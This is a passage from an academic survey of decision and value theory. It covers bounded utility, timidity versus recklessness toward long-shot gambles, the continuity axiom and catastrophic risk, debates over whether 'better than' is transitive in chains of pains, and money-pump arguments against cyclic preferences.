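An upper limit on utility also leads to odd preferences for long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy can therefore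 be better, even though the conspiracy theory is unlikely.

A person who always refuses such bets can end up with cyclic preferences. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney considers someone who always prefers a small improvement in every outcome to a small increase in the probability of an astronomically better outcome. If there is no best or worst outcome, a series of these choices can leave that person with a gamble they consider worse than the one they started with.

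### Problems for reckless rankings

Recklessness may look bad partly because nobody can imagine prizes as large as 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Beckstead and Thomas take this possibility seriously, but they also argue against recklessness without relying on intuitions about particular huge prizes. Their argument generalizes the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on the nth toss. The average winnings are infinite, because a ½ chance of $2, a ¼ chance of $4 and so on each add a dollar to the average (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022).

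On a reckless ranking, we can build a similar gamble without assuming expected utility theory. For any prize x₀, there is a prize x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than getting x₀ for certain. There is then a prize x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than getting x₁ for certain, and so on, halving the probability each time. Let G be the gamble that gives x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, and so on.

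G is at least as good as a ¼ chance of x₂ alone, since it gives x₂ in the same cases and something extra in the others. So G is better than getting x₁ for sure. The same reasoning shows that G is better than every prize it could give. If we also accept that a gamble is better than G whenever it is better than every prize G could give, then G is better than itself. Anyone with a reckless ranking must either reject this principle or deny that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

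Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a hundred sure years, the same chance of an infinite life is better too. This holds for any number of sure years and any chance above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain infinite value is impossible to achieve. They can spend their resources on a finite utopia or on research into infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably continue the research until they were absolutely certain it would fail.

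People who doubt recklessness may still find it hard to avoid. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is true and weighs the theories by their expected utility. Her overall utility function is then a weighted sum of the functions in the theories she takes seriously. If one of these functions has no upper limit and no other theory cancels it out, the sum has no upper limit either. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely.

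They find both timidity and recklessness deeply unattractive. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think readers could fairly become more confident in rejecting it, since their argument raises new problems only for the alternatives. Barrett's *In Defense of Moderation* (2024) instead defends the common-sense refusal to trade a sure thing for a tiny chance of something larger.

### Which replies to the pain chain still work?

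Calling two neighbouring tickets incomparable does not avoid the three-way choice. A ranking is timid if a ticket is *no worse than* any ticket with a slightly lower probability, and incomparable tickets are no worse than each other. As in the pain chain, the tickets would also have to remain incomparable however many years the devil added.

Vagueness is easier to apply, because the chain contains a sorites of the kind that Thomas finds in all spectrum arguments. A probability is *high enough* if some length of life with that probability would be better than the sure year. A probability of 0.999 is high enough. If one probability in the chain is high enough, the next one seems to be too, yet one in 10²¹ does not seem high enough. As with pains, vagueness would still leave a break somewhere. Since probability has no natural dividing line, it is unclear what would limit where the break could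 be.

As in the pain chain, anyone who distrusts judgments about large numbers has reason to doubt most of the steps as well as the endpoint comparison. A chain short enough to imagine needs bigger drops in probability. For example, if Ann starts with one sure day, and each swap triples the time and halves the probability, ten swaps give her about a 1 in 1,000 chance of 162 years. But halving the probability is not a slight change, so someone could reasonably refuse one of the swaps. Rachels's one-day chain of headaches had the same weakness.

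The threshold rule for pain is even less plausible when probabilities are involved. If we compare gambles first by their expected pain above intensity 50, even a one in 10²¹ chance of a second at intensity 51 is worse than a billion years at 50 for certain. Sidgwick's remark that nobody avoids risk to this extent also applies here.

A limit on utility works for both chains. Stopping the ticket chain requires a limit on how good a happy life can be, while the endpoint judgement about pain requires only a limit on how bad a hangnail can be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness, because extra years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

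### Do small risks of disaster refute the continuity axiom?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann derived expected utility theory from a set of axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. *Continuity* concerns any three outcomes A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. It requires some probability p such that

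B ∼ (A with probability p, otherwise C)

For Ann, A might be a very long life, B a sure year and C death tonight. With the utility function t / (100 + t), the sure year is as good as about a 2 per cent chance of 100 years or a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 years. As the life gets longer, the probability needed to match the sure year falls towards 1 in 101 but never goes below it. So Ann satisfies continuity, but she would not swap the sure year for a 1 in 200 chance of a longer life, however long. If utility had no upper limit, the probability needed would fall towards zero.

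The usual objection to continuity concerns disasters. In Temkin's 2001 example, B is an income of over a million dollars a year, A is one dollar more and C is nothing. Continuity implies that some chance of an extra dollar is worth some risk of losing everything. If every dollar has the same utility, someone with a million dollars should accept a risk of almost one in a million. Many people think no chance of an extra dollar is worth *any* risk of losing everything.

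Defenders of continuity reply that people take risks like this all the time. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of crossing a road again to pick up a £5 note. But he agrees with Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) that this shows only what people do. Someone who refused such a risk might still be rational.

Temkin tried to show that the refusal requires rejecting some other principle. He imagined incomes that fall to zero one dollar at a time and assumed continuity only for neighbouring incomes, so that a good enough chance of gaining a dollar can make up for the risk of losing one. He argued that this assumption, transitivity and a principle about substituting equally good prizes together imply continuity for the extreme case as well. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that his proof is circular, because it uses expected utilities,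 which already guarantee continuity.

Their own proof avoids this. Suppose there are five outcomes, from a (best) to e (worst), and, for simplicity, that an even chance of moving up or down one place is always exactly as good as staying put.

1. b is as good as an even chance of a or c.
2. Replace c with an even chance of b or d. The gamble now gives a with probability ½, b with ¼ and d with ¼.
3. Replace d with an even chance of c or e. The gamble now gives a with probability ½, b with ¼, c with ⅛ and e with ⅛.

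By transitivity, b is as good as a gamble that has a 1 in 8 chance of the worst outcome and whose best outcome, a, is slightly better than b. Adding more steps lowers the risk, but never to zero. Someone who refuses every risk of disaster for a small gain will find this as unwelcome as continuity, though it differs slightly from continuity because the gamble also includes intermediate outcomes.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the substitution principle is questionable. Someone might consider $1,000 for sure exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of $3,000, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $3,000 to a 50 per cent chance of $1,000. Once both options are risky, the extra safety may matter less to her. But giving up the principle does not solve the problem, because they reach the same result without it if continuity also holds for gambles only slightly worse than an outcome.

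Stefánsson reports that Jensen (2012) also explored weaker forms of continuity and derived the full continuity axiom from one of them, using assumptions close to independence. Stefánsson replaces those assumptions with a trade-off premise, under which a higher probability of the good outcome in a gamble can make up for a slightly worse bad outcome. He worsens the bad outcome one place at a time, and he too arrives at a gamble that risks the worst outcome for the smallest possible improvement.

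Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that continuity fails even for some neighbouring outcomes. Somewhere in Temkin's series, incomes stop being satisfactory, and a person may reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory income for an extra dollar. The boundary is vague, so no particular step clearly violates continuity, and they compare the argument to a sorites.

This position is consistent but has an implausible consequence. If the line were at $40,000, a person who refused every such risk would turn down a bet that had a one-in-a-billion chance of lowering her income to $39,999 and would otherwise raise it to $40,001. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant that this refusal is harder to defend than a refusal to risk disaster, because the differences are small. The examples of disaster are therefore not enough to refute continuity, since anyone who relies on them must reject some principle about small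 differences that also seems secure.

Stefánsson offers a compromise that keeps continuity among non-catastrophic outcomes. A person may risk a catastrophe only for a prize far enough above what she already has. Suppose there are ten outcomes, only the worst is catastrophic, and the prize must be at least seven places above her current outcome. Someone at the third-worst outcome could then accept some gamble between the best and the worst, but someone at the fourth-worst could not. Stefánsson admits that people who would not risk a catastrophe for any prize may reject even this compromise.

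Putting a bound on utility would not satisfy those people either. As long as utilities are ordinary numbers and gambles are worth their expected utility, some risk of the worst outcome is always small enough to accept for a better prize. A bound can justify Ann's refusal of a tiny chance of an enormous reward, but not a refusal of every tiny risk of disaster.

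## Could "better than" itself fail to be transitive?

Rachels keeps every step in his chain and the endpoint judgement, and so gives up transitivity. His view would be easier to accept with an explanation of how "better than" could fail to be transitive, and Temkin has developed the best-known one.

### Duration in one comparison, intensity in another

Temkin contrasts two views of value. On the first, the *Internal Aspects View*, how good or bad a history is depends only on what happens in it. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, explains this with Temkin's image of scores. We score each of two histories by itself and then see which score is higher. If the scores are single numbers, the resulting ranking is transitive.

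In *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, Horta (2014) explains that on the *Essentially Comparative View*, an outcome's value can change depending on the alternative it is compared with. For example, duration could determine which of two pains is worse when their intensities are close, while intensity could determine it when they are far apart.

A simple rule shows how "worse than" could fail to be transitive. If two pains differ in intensity by 60 points or more, the more intense one is worse. Otherwise, the one with the higher total (intensity times years) is worse.

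| Comparison | Gap in intensity | What decides | Worse pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year at 100 and 100 years at 50 | 50 | Totals of 100 and 5,000 | 100 years at 50 |
| 100 years at 50 and 10,000 years at 1 | 49 | Totals of 5,000 and 10,000 | 10,000 years at 1 |
| 1 year at 100 and 10,000 years at 1 | 99 | Intensity | 1 year at 100 |

These three pains form a cycle. The rule also applies to a longer chain in which intensity falls one point at a time. Each pain is worse than the one before it if it lasts long enough, but no duration at intensity 1 is worse than a year at 100.

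Temkin bases the Essentially Comparative View partly on examples about pain and partly on the idea that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Muñoz states a principle of this kind, on which one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The principle assumes that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. The numbers below are levels of wellbeing, and a dash means that the person never exists.

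| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | – |
| Betty | – | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | – | 20 |

World 1 is better than World 2, because Alan is the only person in both and is happier in World 1. In the same way, World 2 is better than World 3 because of Betty, and World 3 is better than World 1 because of Chico. Alan's happiness in World 1 counts in that world's favour when we compare it with World 2, but not when we compare it with World 3, where he does not exist.

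Horta points out that these cases and the chains of pain are independent, so an argument from one may succeed even if an argument from the other fails. In Rachels's chain, the same person exists in every history, so no comparison leaves out anyone's wellbeing. The claim that duration is irrelevant when we compare Z with A needs its own justification.

Temkin is also more cautious than his reputation suggests. He once presented his arguments as showing that "better than" is not transitive, but he calls this "misleading, at best" in a passage that Pummer quotes. He claims instead that several views that many people find deeply compelling are incompatible. He is as reluctant to give up transitivity as any of the others, but he thinks that trying to reconcile them while giving up little or nothing is "a fool's quest". In a later lecture, he describes the way forward as "murky, at best". So he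 offers the Essentially Comparative View as an account of how transitivity could fail, without insisting that it does.

### Does comparative value threaten transitivity?

Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, finds two claims in Temkin's description of the view. The weaker is that some outcomes have no degree of goodness that depends only on their own features. The stronger is that the features of two outcomes may not settle which is better, because that may also depend on what other options are available.

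The weaker claim is compatible with transitivity. Handfield proves this with an invented relation, "more fleepish than". One object is more fleepish than another if it is at least two inches taller. If their heights differ by less than two inches, neither is more fleepish than the other. An object has no degree of fleepishness of its own, but the relation is transitive. If Ann is at least two inches taller than Beth, and Beth is at least two inches taller than Carol, then Ann is at least four inches taller than Carol.

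Handfield suggests that if the stronger claim is true, we should test transitivity with a fixed set of options. Temkin's examples compare A and B when only those two are available, then B and C when only those two are available, and so on, so they leave open whether the ranking is transitive within each set. Transitivity within each set would be enough to guide choice, because every finite set would then contain an option that is no worse than any other.

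Handfield warns that giving up more than this could threaten asymmetry as well. If the available options can affect which of two outcomes is better, A might be better than B when they are the only options but worse than B when a third is available. In *Reply to Horta* (2014), Temkin holds that "better than" is asymmetric on the Essentially Comparative View too.

But Handfield's proposal does not fit Rachels's chain very well. Someone can apparently judge that six hours of a mild headache are better than five minutes of agony without knowing what other headaches were available. Handfield acknowledges that if the relevant set always contains just the two things we are comparing, betterness depends only on their own features and can still form a cycle.

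Voorhoeve protects transitivity by describing the options more finely. He imagines three ways of helping people:

- *Death*: cure one young person of a terminal illness.
- *Considerable*: save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment.
- *Very Slight*: save several billion people from a very slight impairment.

He considers a principle on which someone's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Suppose that the claims of the 10,000 outweigh the claim of the dying person, and that the claims of the billions outweigh those of the 10,000. In a choice between Death and Very Slight, however, the claims of the billions are too weak to count, so we should cure the dying person. This looks like a cycle. Voorhoeve replies that saving the billions when their claims count is a different outcome from saving them when their claims do not count. The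 ranking is then transitive:

Very Slight (claims count) ≻ Considerable ≻ Death ≻ Very Slight (claims do not count)

Temkin objects that transitivity then no longer applies to the options we started with. Voorhoeve answers that it still has consequences for the finer options. For example, it implies that Considerable is better than saving the billions when their claims do not count.

This solution depends on people having competing claims, but Rachels's chain involves only one person. To extend it, we would have to say that 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain are a different outcome when the alternative is a year of agony. Voorhoeve instead argues that we should distrust our judgements about the single-life chain.

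### Cycles from fixed values

Value can be internal without guaranteeing that "better than" is transitive. Handfield illustrates this with a second relation, "more ertnog". If two objects differ in height by at least two inches, the taller one is more ertnog. Otherwise, the heavier one is.

| | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 inches | 5 pounds |
| B | 12 inches | 4 pounds |
| C | 13 inches | 3 pounds |

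A is more ertnog than B because A is heavier, and B is more ertnog than C because B is heavier. But C is more ertnog than A because C is two inches taller. No object's height or weight changes from one comparison to the next.

Muñoz concludes that the Internal Aspects View guarantees transitivity only if we also assume that a value is a single number. If values have several dimensions, a ranking can be cyclic even though the values never change. His main example draws on voting theory. Alan, Betty and Chico are choosing one snack for everybody, and the numbers show how much each person would enjoy each option.

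| Snack | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose one snack is better than another if most of a group of three people would enjoy it more. Apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples, each by two people to one. Adding up the three people's enjoyment scores would instead give a transitive ranking of apples (11), bananas (7) and cherries (3). Muñoz uses the example to show that the way we combine dimensions can produce a cycle by itself. He does not recommend majority rule for values, since it ignores how much Alan, one of the three, would enjoy the apples.

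He treats spectrum arguments in the same way, using a sequence of a hundred populations, each larger and less happy than the last. Each population has a fixed average and a fixed total of wellbeing. If two averages are less than 99 points apart, the population with the higher total is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. The rule for pains with a 60-point gap works the same way. We can describe it as comparative, with duration mattering in some comparisons but not others, or say that each pain has a fixed intensity and duration.

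Muñoz prefers fixed values, because a large total makes a population good in one way even when it doesn't affect the ranking. He admits that the two descriptions may differ only in notation. Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, also argued that the Internal Aspects View can allow failures of transitivity. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, answered that Persson's version would lose many features of practical reasoning that most supporters of the view want to keep.

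If Muñoz is right, someone can defend reversals without claiming that an option's value depends on what it is compared with. But they need a plausible way of combining intensity and duration that is not equivalent to giving each pain a single number.

### Fred's lunch

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes an everyday case in which he thinks combining dimensions this way is reasonable. Fred plans to buy a slice of pizza for $2, then remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4. The extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he switches to the spaghetti. For another $2 he could have saltimbocca, a veal dish he likes much more than spaghetti, so he switches again. But at $6 the saltimbocca costs $4 more than the pizza, and $4 does matter to him, so he goes back to the pizza.

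Baumann gives numbers to the differences between the lunches and adds them up.

| Choice | Advantage in taste | Advantage in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

The differences in taste add up, since 0.3 and 0.3 make 0.6, but the differences in price do not. Fred notices the extra $2 each time, so his preferences don't cycle because he overlooked it. Baumann concludes that someone who judges by two or more criteria can have cyclic preferences without being irrational, if at least one criterion is non-linear in this way. Kurt, by contrast, prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana on taste alone. Baumann thinks Kurt probably is irrational, because his cycle has no similar explanation.

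A critic may reply that Fred should first decide how good each lunch is before comparing them. Baumann answers that no option has an absolute utility, because we can judge how desirable something is only by comparing it with something else. Even if he is right, his point does not justify the cycle. Fred could compare every lunch with the same alternative, such as skipping lunch, and rank the lunches by how much better each is than that. This ranking would be transitive, even though it was based only on comparisons.

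So Baumann also has to explain why Fred may trust his direct comparisons more than such a ranking. He mainly argues that Fred deserves a presumption of innocence, and that calling him irrational just because his preferences are cyclic would assume what is in dispute. But a critic can object to Fred's preferences without appealing to transitivity, because the $4 he refuses to spend is made up of the two sums of $2 he dismissed as negligible.

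Baumann distinguishes his argument from spectrum arguments on the grounds that it needs only three options, does not depend on how much intensity we can trade for how much duration, and concerns preference rather than betterness. The first difference is smaller than it looks, because Rachels's three headaches also form a cycle. The scoring rule that explained that cycle has the same form as Fred's, except that the drops in intensity were what did not simply add up. If Fred is not irrational, someone who compares headaches by that rule may not be irrational either, but her preferences could still be a poor guide to which headache is worse. Baumann accepts that if betterness does not depend on what a person prefers, someone may rationally prefer the worse of two things without knowing that it is worse.

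### A break that does not depend on transitivity

The main attraction of giving up transitivity is that nobody has to say that a slight drop in intensity outweighs any amount of extra time. Pummer argues that a similar claim comes back anyway. His original trade-off premise, Tradeoffs, compares each pain with its neighbour. He also formulates a premise called Tradeoffs*, which compares both neighbours with some third pain. If the third pain is two years of torture, the premise is:

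*If some duration of a pain is worse than two years of torture, then some duration of a slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture.*

The argument then goes as follows.

1. Three years of torture are worse than two years of torture.
2. By Tradeoffs*, some number of years at the next intensity down is worse than two years of torture.
3. The same is true of the intensity after that, and so on down to the hangnail.
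4. So some number of years of a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

Every comparison is with the same two years of torture, so the argument never uses transitivity. It closely resembles the sorites about pains that are "bad enough", although in that sorites transitivity helped support the main premise. Pummer agrees that his version is a sorites.

Someone could accept Tradeoffs but reject Tradeoffs*, for example by using the rule with a gap of 60 points. On that rule, five years at intensity 41 (a total of 205) are worse than two years at 100 (a total of 200), and six years at 40 (a total of 240) are worse than the five years at 41. But 40 is 60 points below 100, so not even a billion years at 40 are worse than two years at 100. Pummer finds this combination very implausible. If extra time can make up for a small drop in intensity when we compare the milder pains with each other,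 it should also be able to do so when we compare each of them with torture.

A critic might say that only people who already believe in transitivity will accept this link between the two premises. Pummer replies that transitivity implies the link but is a much broader claim, since the link concerns only pains that are slightly milder and much longer. He thinks the link's appeal comes from the idea that we should treat like cases alike. A supporter of the Essentially Comparative View could still deny that the cases are alike, because comparing a pain with torture may make different factors relevant. Pummer answers that Temkin finds transitivity plausible even though he defends that view, so the link can remain plausible too.

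If no hangnail, however long it lasts, is worse than two years of torture, then Tradeoffs* fails at some step, whether or not "worse than" is transitive. As the pains get milder, we reach one that would be worse than the torture if it lasted long enough, followed by a slightly milder one that never would be. Giving up transitivity only lets us say that the milder of these two pains can still be worse than the other when we compare them directly.

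The argument does not rule out every cycle. Someone might claim only that Rachels's history Z is better than A, and accept that an even longer mild pain would be worse than A. The scoring rule for the three headaches fits this position, because it puts no limit on the points for duration. It satisfies Tradeoffs* but still produces a cycle.

Pummer concludes that the chain of pains gives us at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, which is not enough given the strong reason to accept it.

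### Is transitivity part of what "better" means?

Broome thinks that no example could refute the transitivity of "better than", because transitivity belongs to the logic of comparatives. To be better is to have more goodness, just as to be heavier is to have more weight. If one suitcase is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, we know that the first is heavier than the third without weighing them. On this view, anyone who says that three things form a cycle of betterness has misunderstood the word "better" or misjudged a case.

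According to Nebel, Temkin replies that "better than" has one sense that is transitive as a matter of logic or language, and another that refers to an important normative relation that need not be transitive. In the second sense, which is the one that interests Temkin, one history is better than another if we would have most reason to prefer it. Handfield describes the reply as an invitation to use a new concept that fits better with our other ideals.

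This reply seems right but limited. If Broome is correct about the word, Rachels should not say that the histories form a cycle of betterness. But he could still say that we have most reason to prefer A to B, B to C, and so on to Z, and also to prefer Z to A. We cannot learn from the grammar of "better" whether reasons can form such a pattern.

Temkin also questions whether comparatives are as orderly as Broome thinks. He imagines a head with many evenly spread hairs. At each step, the head gains many more hairs, but its hair becomes slightly less evenly spread. Each change seems to make the head hairier, yet the last head has a bald spot six inches across and seems bald. Temkin suggests that we use different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than". A slight change in how the hair is spread might settle whether a head is hairy, but not, by itself, which of two heads is hairier.

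Nebel finds this hard to believe. If the number of hairs helps determine which of two heads is hairier, it should also help determine whether a head is hairy. He thinks the same connection between an adjective and its comparative holds for "good" and "bad", and uses it in another argument against cycles.

### Adding three years of ecstasy

Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every history in his doubling version of Rachels's chain. He supposes that this is just enough to make up for a year of agony, so that A is neither good nor bad overall. Readers who disagree can change the amount of ecstasy or shorten the agony.

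| History | Pain | Pleasure | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year of agony | 3 years of ecstasy | Neither good nor bad |
| B | 2 years, slightly less intense | 3 years of ecstasy | Worse than A |
| C | 4 years, slightly less intense | 3 years of ecstasy | Worse than B |
| D | 8 years, slightly less intense | 3 years of ecstasy | Worse than C, and bad |
| … | twice as long at each step | 3 years of ecstasy | Worse than the one before |
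| Z | about 33.5 million years of mild pain | 3 years of ecstasy | Worse than Y, but better than A |

He then relies on the *badness principle*, which says that anything worse than something bad is also bad. D is bad and E is worse than D, so E is bad. F is worse than E, so F is bad too, and so on to Z. But Z is supposed to be better than A, which is not bad. Someone who accepts the reversal must therefore say that a bad history is better than one that is not bad. The argument does not assume transitivity, because each step concludes only that the next history is bad.

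In the version Nebel finds most compelling, the pleasures also change. The first history contains about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last history contains three years of ecstasy and about 33.5 million years of mild pain. Each step seems to make things much worse. But someone who shares Rachels's endpoint judgements would call the first history bad and the last one good. By the badness principle, if the first history is bad, so is every later one, including the last.

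This second chain is also a problem for people who say that some neighbouring histories are on a par. Nebel thinks that if two things are comparable and only one is bad, the bad one is worse. So if the first history is bad and the next is either worse than the first or on a par with it, the next must be bad too, and the argument continues as before.

A defender of cycles could reject the badness principle. Nebel replies that the resulting attitudes are hard to make sense of. Using the matching principle for "good", he imagines that we ought to want one outcome and ought to prefer a second to it, but that it is not true that we ought to want the second. He thinks nobody could have this combination of attitudes. The defender could instead deny that anything is good or bad, but then a long life of nothing but agony would not be bad.

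Baumann offers a less drastic answer. He accepts that good things are always better than bad ones and concludes that cycles can occur only among options that are all good or all bad. He does not consider this restriction arbitrary, because the principle and his argument for cycles are each plausible on their own.

Baumann's restriction avoids the contradiction, but it implies that at least one of the judgements that produced the original cycle is false in Nebel's first chain. So one pain might be worse than another in the original chain, but stop being worse once we add the same three years of ecstasy to both histories. Nebel thinks this position has no plausibility, and the restriction leaves open which judgement changes and why the ecstasy would change it.

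Nebel also considers whether betterness might depend on a reference point, such as the way things actually are. Our reference point could then shift as we move along the chain, so that the judgements never conflict relative to any single reference point. This does not seem to help when we have to decide which of these lives, if any, to give someone who does not yet exist. None of them is the status quo, and the same judgements still seem to form a cycle. Nebel suspects that the problem comes from the vagueness of "bad", because the claim that each history is bad if the one before is bad looks like the premise of a sorites.

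### Sharing out the headaches

Cycles also conflict with two simple principles about groups of people. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol are alike in every respect that affects their wellbeing, and each must have one of Rachels's three headaches.

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 minutes of agony | 6 hours of a mild headache |
| Beth | 40 minutes of a moderate headache | 5 minutes of agony |
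| Carol | 6 hours of a mild headache | 40 minutes of a moderate headache |

If the headaches form the cycle that Rachels describes, all three women are better off in the second arrangement. According to the *dominance* principle, a change that makes everyone better off increases their overall wellbeing. But both arrangements contain the same three headaches, and the women are exactly alike, so by the *permutation* principle it makes no difference to overall wellbeing who has which headache. The two principles cannot both be true if the headaches form a cycle.

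The conflict gets stranger if we repeat the change. A second exchange of the same kind makes everyone better off again, and so does a third, but after the third each woman has the headache she started with.

Temkin has an example that seems to count against the permutation principle. A hundred people have a disease, and in the first outcome they experience 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of suffering. In the second outcome, the person who had 1 unit has 100, and everyone else has one unit less than in the first. Temkin sees some reason to think that the first outcome is better, because one person loses so much in the second while the others each gain so little. But that reason concerns the strength of people's claims to be helped, and does not show that there is more suffering in the second outcome. The permutation principle is only about how well off people are overall.

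Baumann discusses a version of the problem with one person and three equally likely circumstances instead of three people. If the possible outcomes form a cycle, one act can give a better outcome than another in every circumstance, even though both acts offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. He accepts that this is implausible and proposes modifying the dominance principle, but he leaves the details open. For Ann, Beth and Carol, a modified principle would have to allow that an exchange can make each of them better off without making the group better off overall.

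## Can a person with such preferences be exploited?

After three exchanges, Ann, Beth and Carol would each be back with the headache she started with, even though every exchange seemed to make all three better off. A trader could take one person through a similar cycle of trades and charge her along the way. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a *money pump*. The agent finds each trade acceptable, but she ends up with what she had at the start and less money. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes set out the argument in 1955, and it became the standard reason for calling cyclic preferences irrational.

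### A pump with four headaches

Suppose Ann will have one of four headaches tomorrow, and she holds a ticket that determines which.

| Ticket | Duration | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | Agony |
| B | 20 minutes | Less intense than A |
| C | 80 minutes | Less intense than B |
| D | 5 hours 20 minutes | Mild |

Each ticket stands for a history, the rest of Ann's life with that headache in it. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to D, but D to A. She starts with ticket A and $100, and a trader offers her four swaps for $1 each.

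| Trade | Ann gives up | Ann gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | $99 |
| 2 | D | C | $98 |
| 3 | C | B | $97 |
| 4 | B | A | $96 |

Ann prefers what she gets to what she gives up in every trade. At the end she has ticket A again but is $4 poorer, and the trader can start over.

The pump works only if the fees never cancel her preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, states this condition for three alternatives. For Ann's four tickets it is

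A − $4 ≻ B − $3 ≻ C − $2 ≻ D − $1 ≻ A

where "A − $4" means ticket A with $4 less. Ann could escape by refusing to pay anything for any swap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so some payment is small enough to leave the preference standing. It can be a payment in money or in anything else she cares about.

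The trader also needs a full cycle. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump therefore does not defend transitivity in general. Someone who thought only that D was no worse than A would have no reason to pay for the first trade. Gustafsson extends the argument to a person who finds A and D equally good. Taking a cent away from A should make her prefer D, and if she still prefers this poorer A to B, it forms a strict cycle with B, C and D. If she finds A and D incomparable, losing a cent need not make her prefer D, and Gustafsson has to argue separately that rational preferences don't allow incomparability.

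### A chain with a thousand steps

With 1,001 histories in the cycle, a full round takes 1,001 trades. If the trader charges for all of them, each fee has to be less than the trade is worth to Ann. Since neighboring histories differ only slightly, some trades may be worth very little to her. If the least valuable one is worth just over a cent, the trader can charge a cent per trade and collect $10.01 per round.

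But the trader only has to charge once, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) note in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In a chain of pains, the natural swap to charge for is the one between the endpoints, where Ann's preference may be strongest. If she would pay $500 to have the mild pain instead of the agony, the trader can charge $500 for that swap and make the other thousand free. She ends up back with the agony and has $500 less. A longer chain requires more trades, but it doesn't have to reduce her loss.

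### What foresight changes

In 1986, Frederic Schick objected that a person who foresees the result of the trades can stop trading. Defenders of the money pump must still assume that Ann knows the whole series of offers in advance, since anyone, however rational, can lose money to someone who knows more.

She can then use *backward induction*. She works out what she would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide what she would do at the one before it, and continues back to the first. Suppose she prefers A to both B and C. The table starts with the last offer.

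| Offer | If she accepts, she ends up with | If she refuses, she ends up with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: B for A | A − $4 | B − $3 | Accept |
| 3: C for B | A − $4 | C − $2 | Accept |
| 2: D for C | A − $4 | D − $1 | Refuse |
| 1: A for D | D − $1 | A | Accept |

Ann therefore trades once and stops. She has no reason to refuse the first trade here, because she knows she will keep D, which she prefers to A. People who give this reply often say instead that she would refuse the first trade.

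Rabinowicz shows that this protection does not depend on the number of alternatives or rounds. Ann correctly predicts where the first trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that result to what she has. In *Money Pumps*, Sobel reaches the same conclusion about George, who has cyclic preferences but uses backward induction.

### A trader who keeps asking

Ann escapes because a refusal ends the trading. Rabinowicz removed this way out by making the trader persistent. The trader still makes four offers, but if Ann refuses one, the trader repeats it as the next offer.

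She accepts the last offer, whatever it is, because she prefers what she would get and no offers follow. At the third offer, she knows she will accept the fourth, so refusing would leave her one trade short of where she would otherwise finish, and she prefers to be one trade further on. The same reasoning applies to the second offer. At the first, accepting leads to four trades and A − $4, while refusing leads to three trades and B − $3. She prefers A − $4, so she accepts all four offers and loses $4, even though she foresees this. Rabinowicz proves that the argument works for any number of alternatives and rounds, as long as the fees never reverse a preference.

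The argument is weakest in assuming that Ann can trust herself to choose rationally later. She concludes by backward induction that she should accept the first offer, but to reach that conclusion she has to predict what she would do after refusing it. If refusing is irrational, it is unclear why she should expect to choose rationally after that. Rabinowicz suggests that in a short pump she could dismiss a lapse or two as isolated mistakes. That is less convincing for a chain of a thousand steps, where she has to predict her choices after hundreds of mistakes.

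Dougherty raises this objection in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking it. The passage Dougherty quotes is about the ordinary pump, where Rabinowicz's claim is correct, but the objection to the persistent pump still holds.

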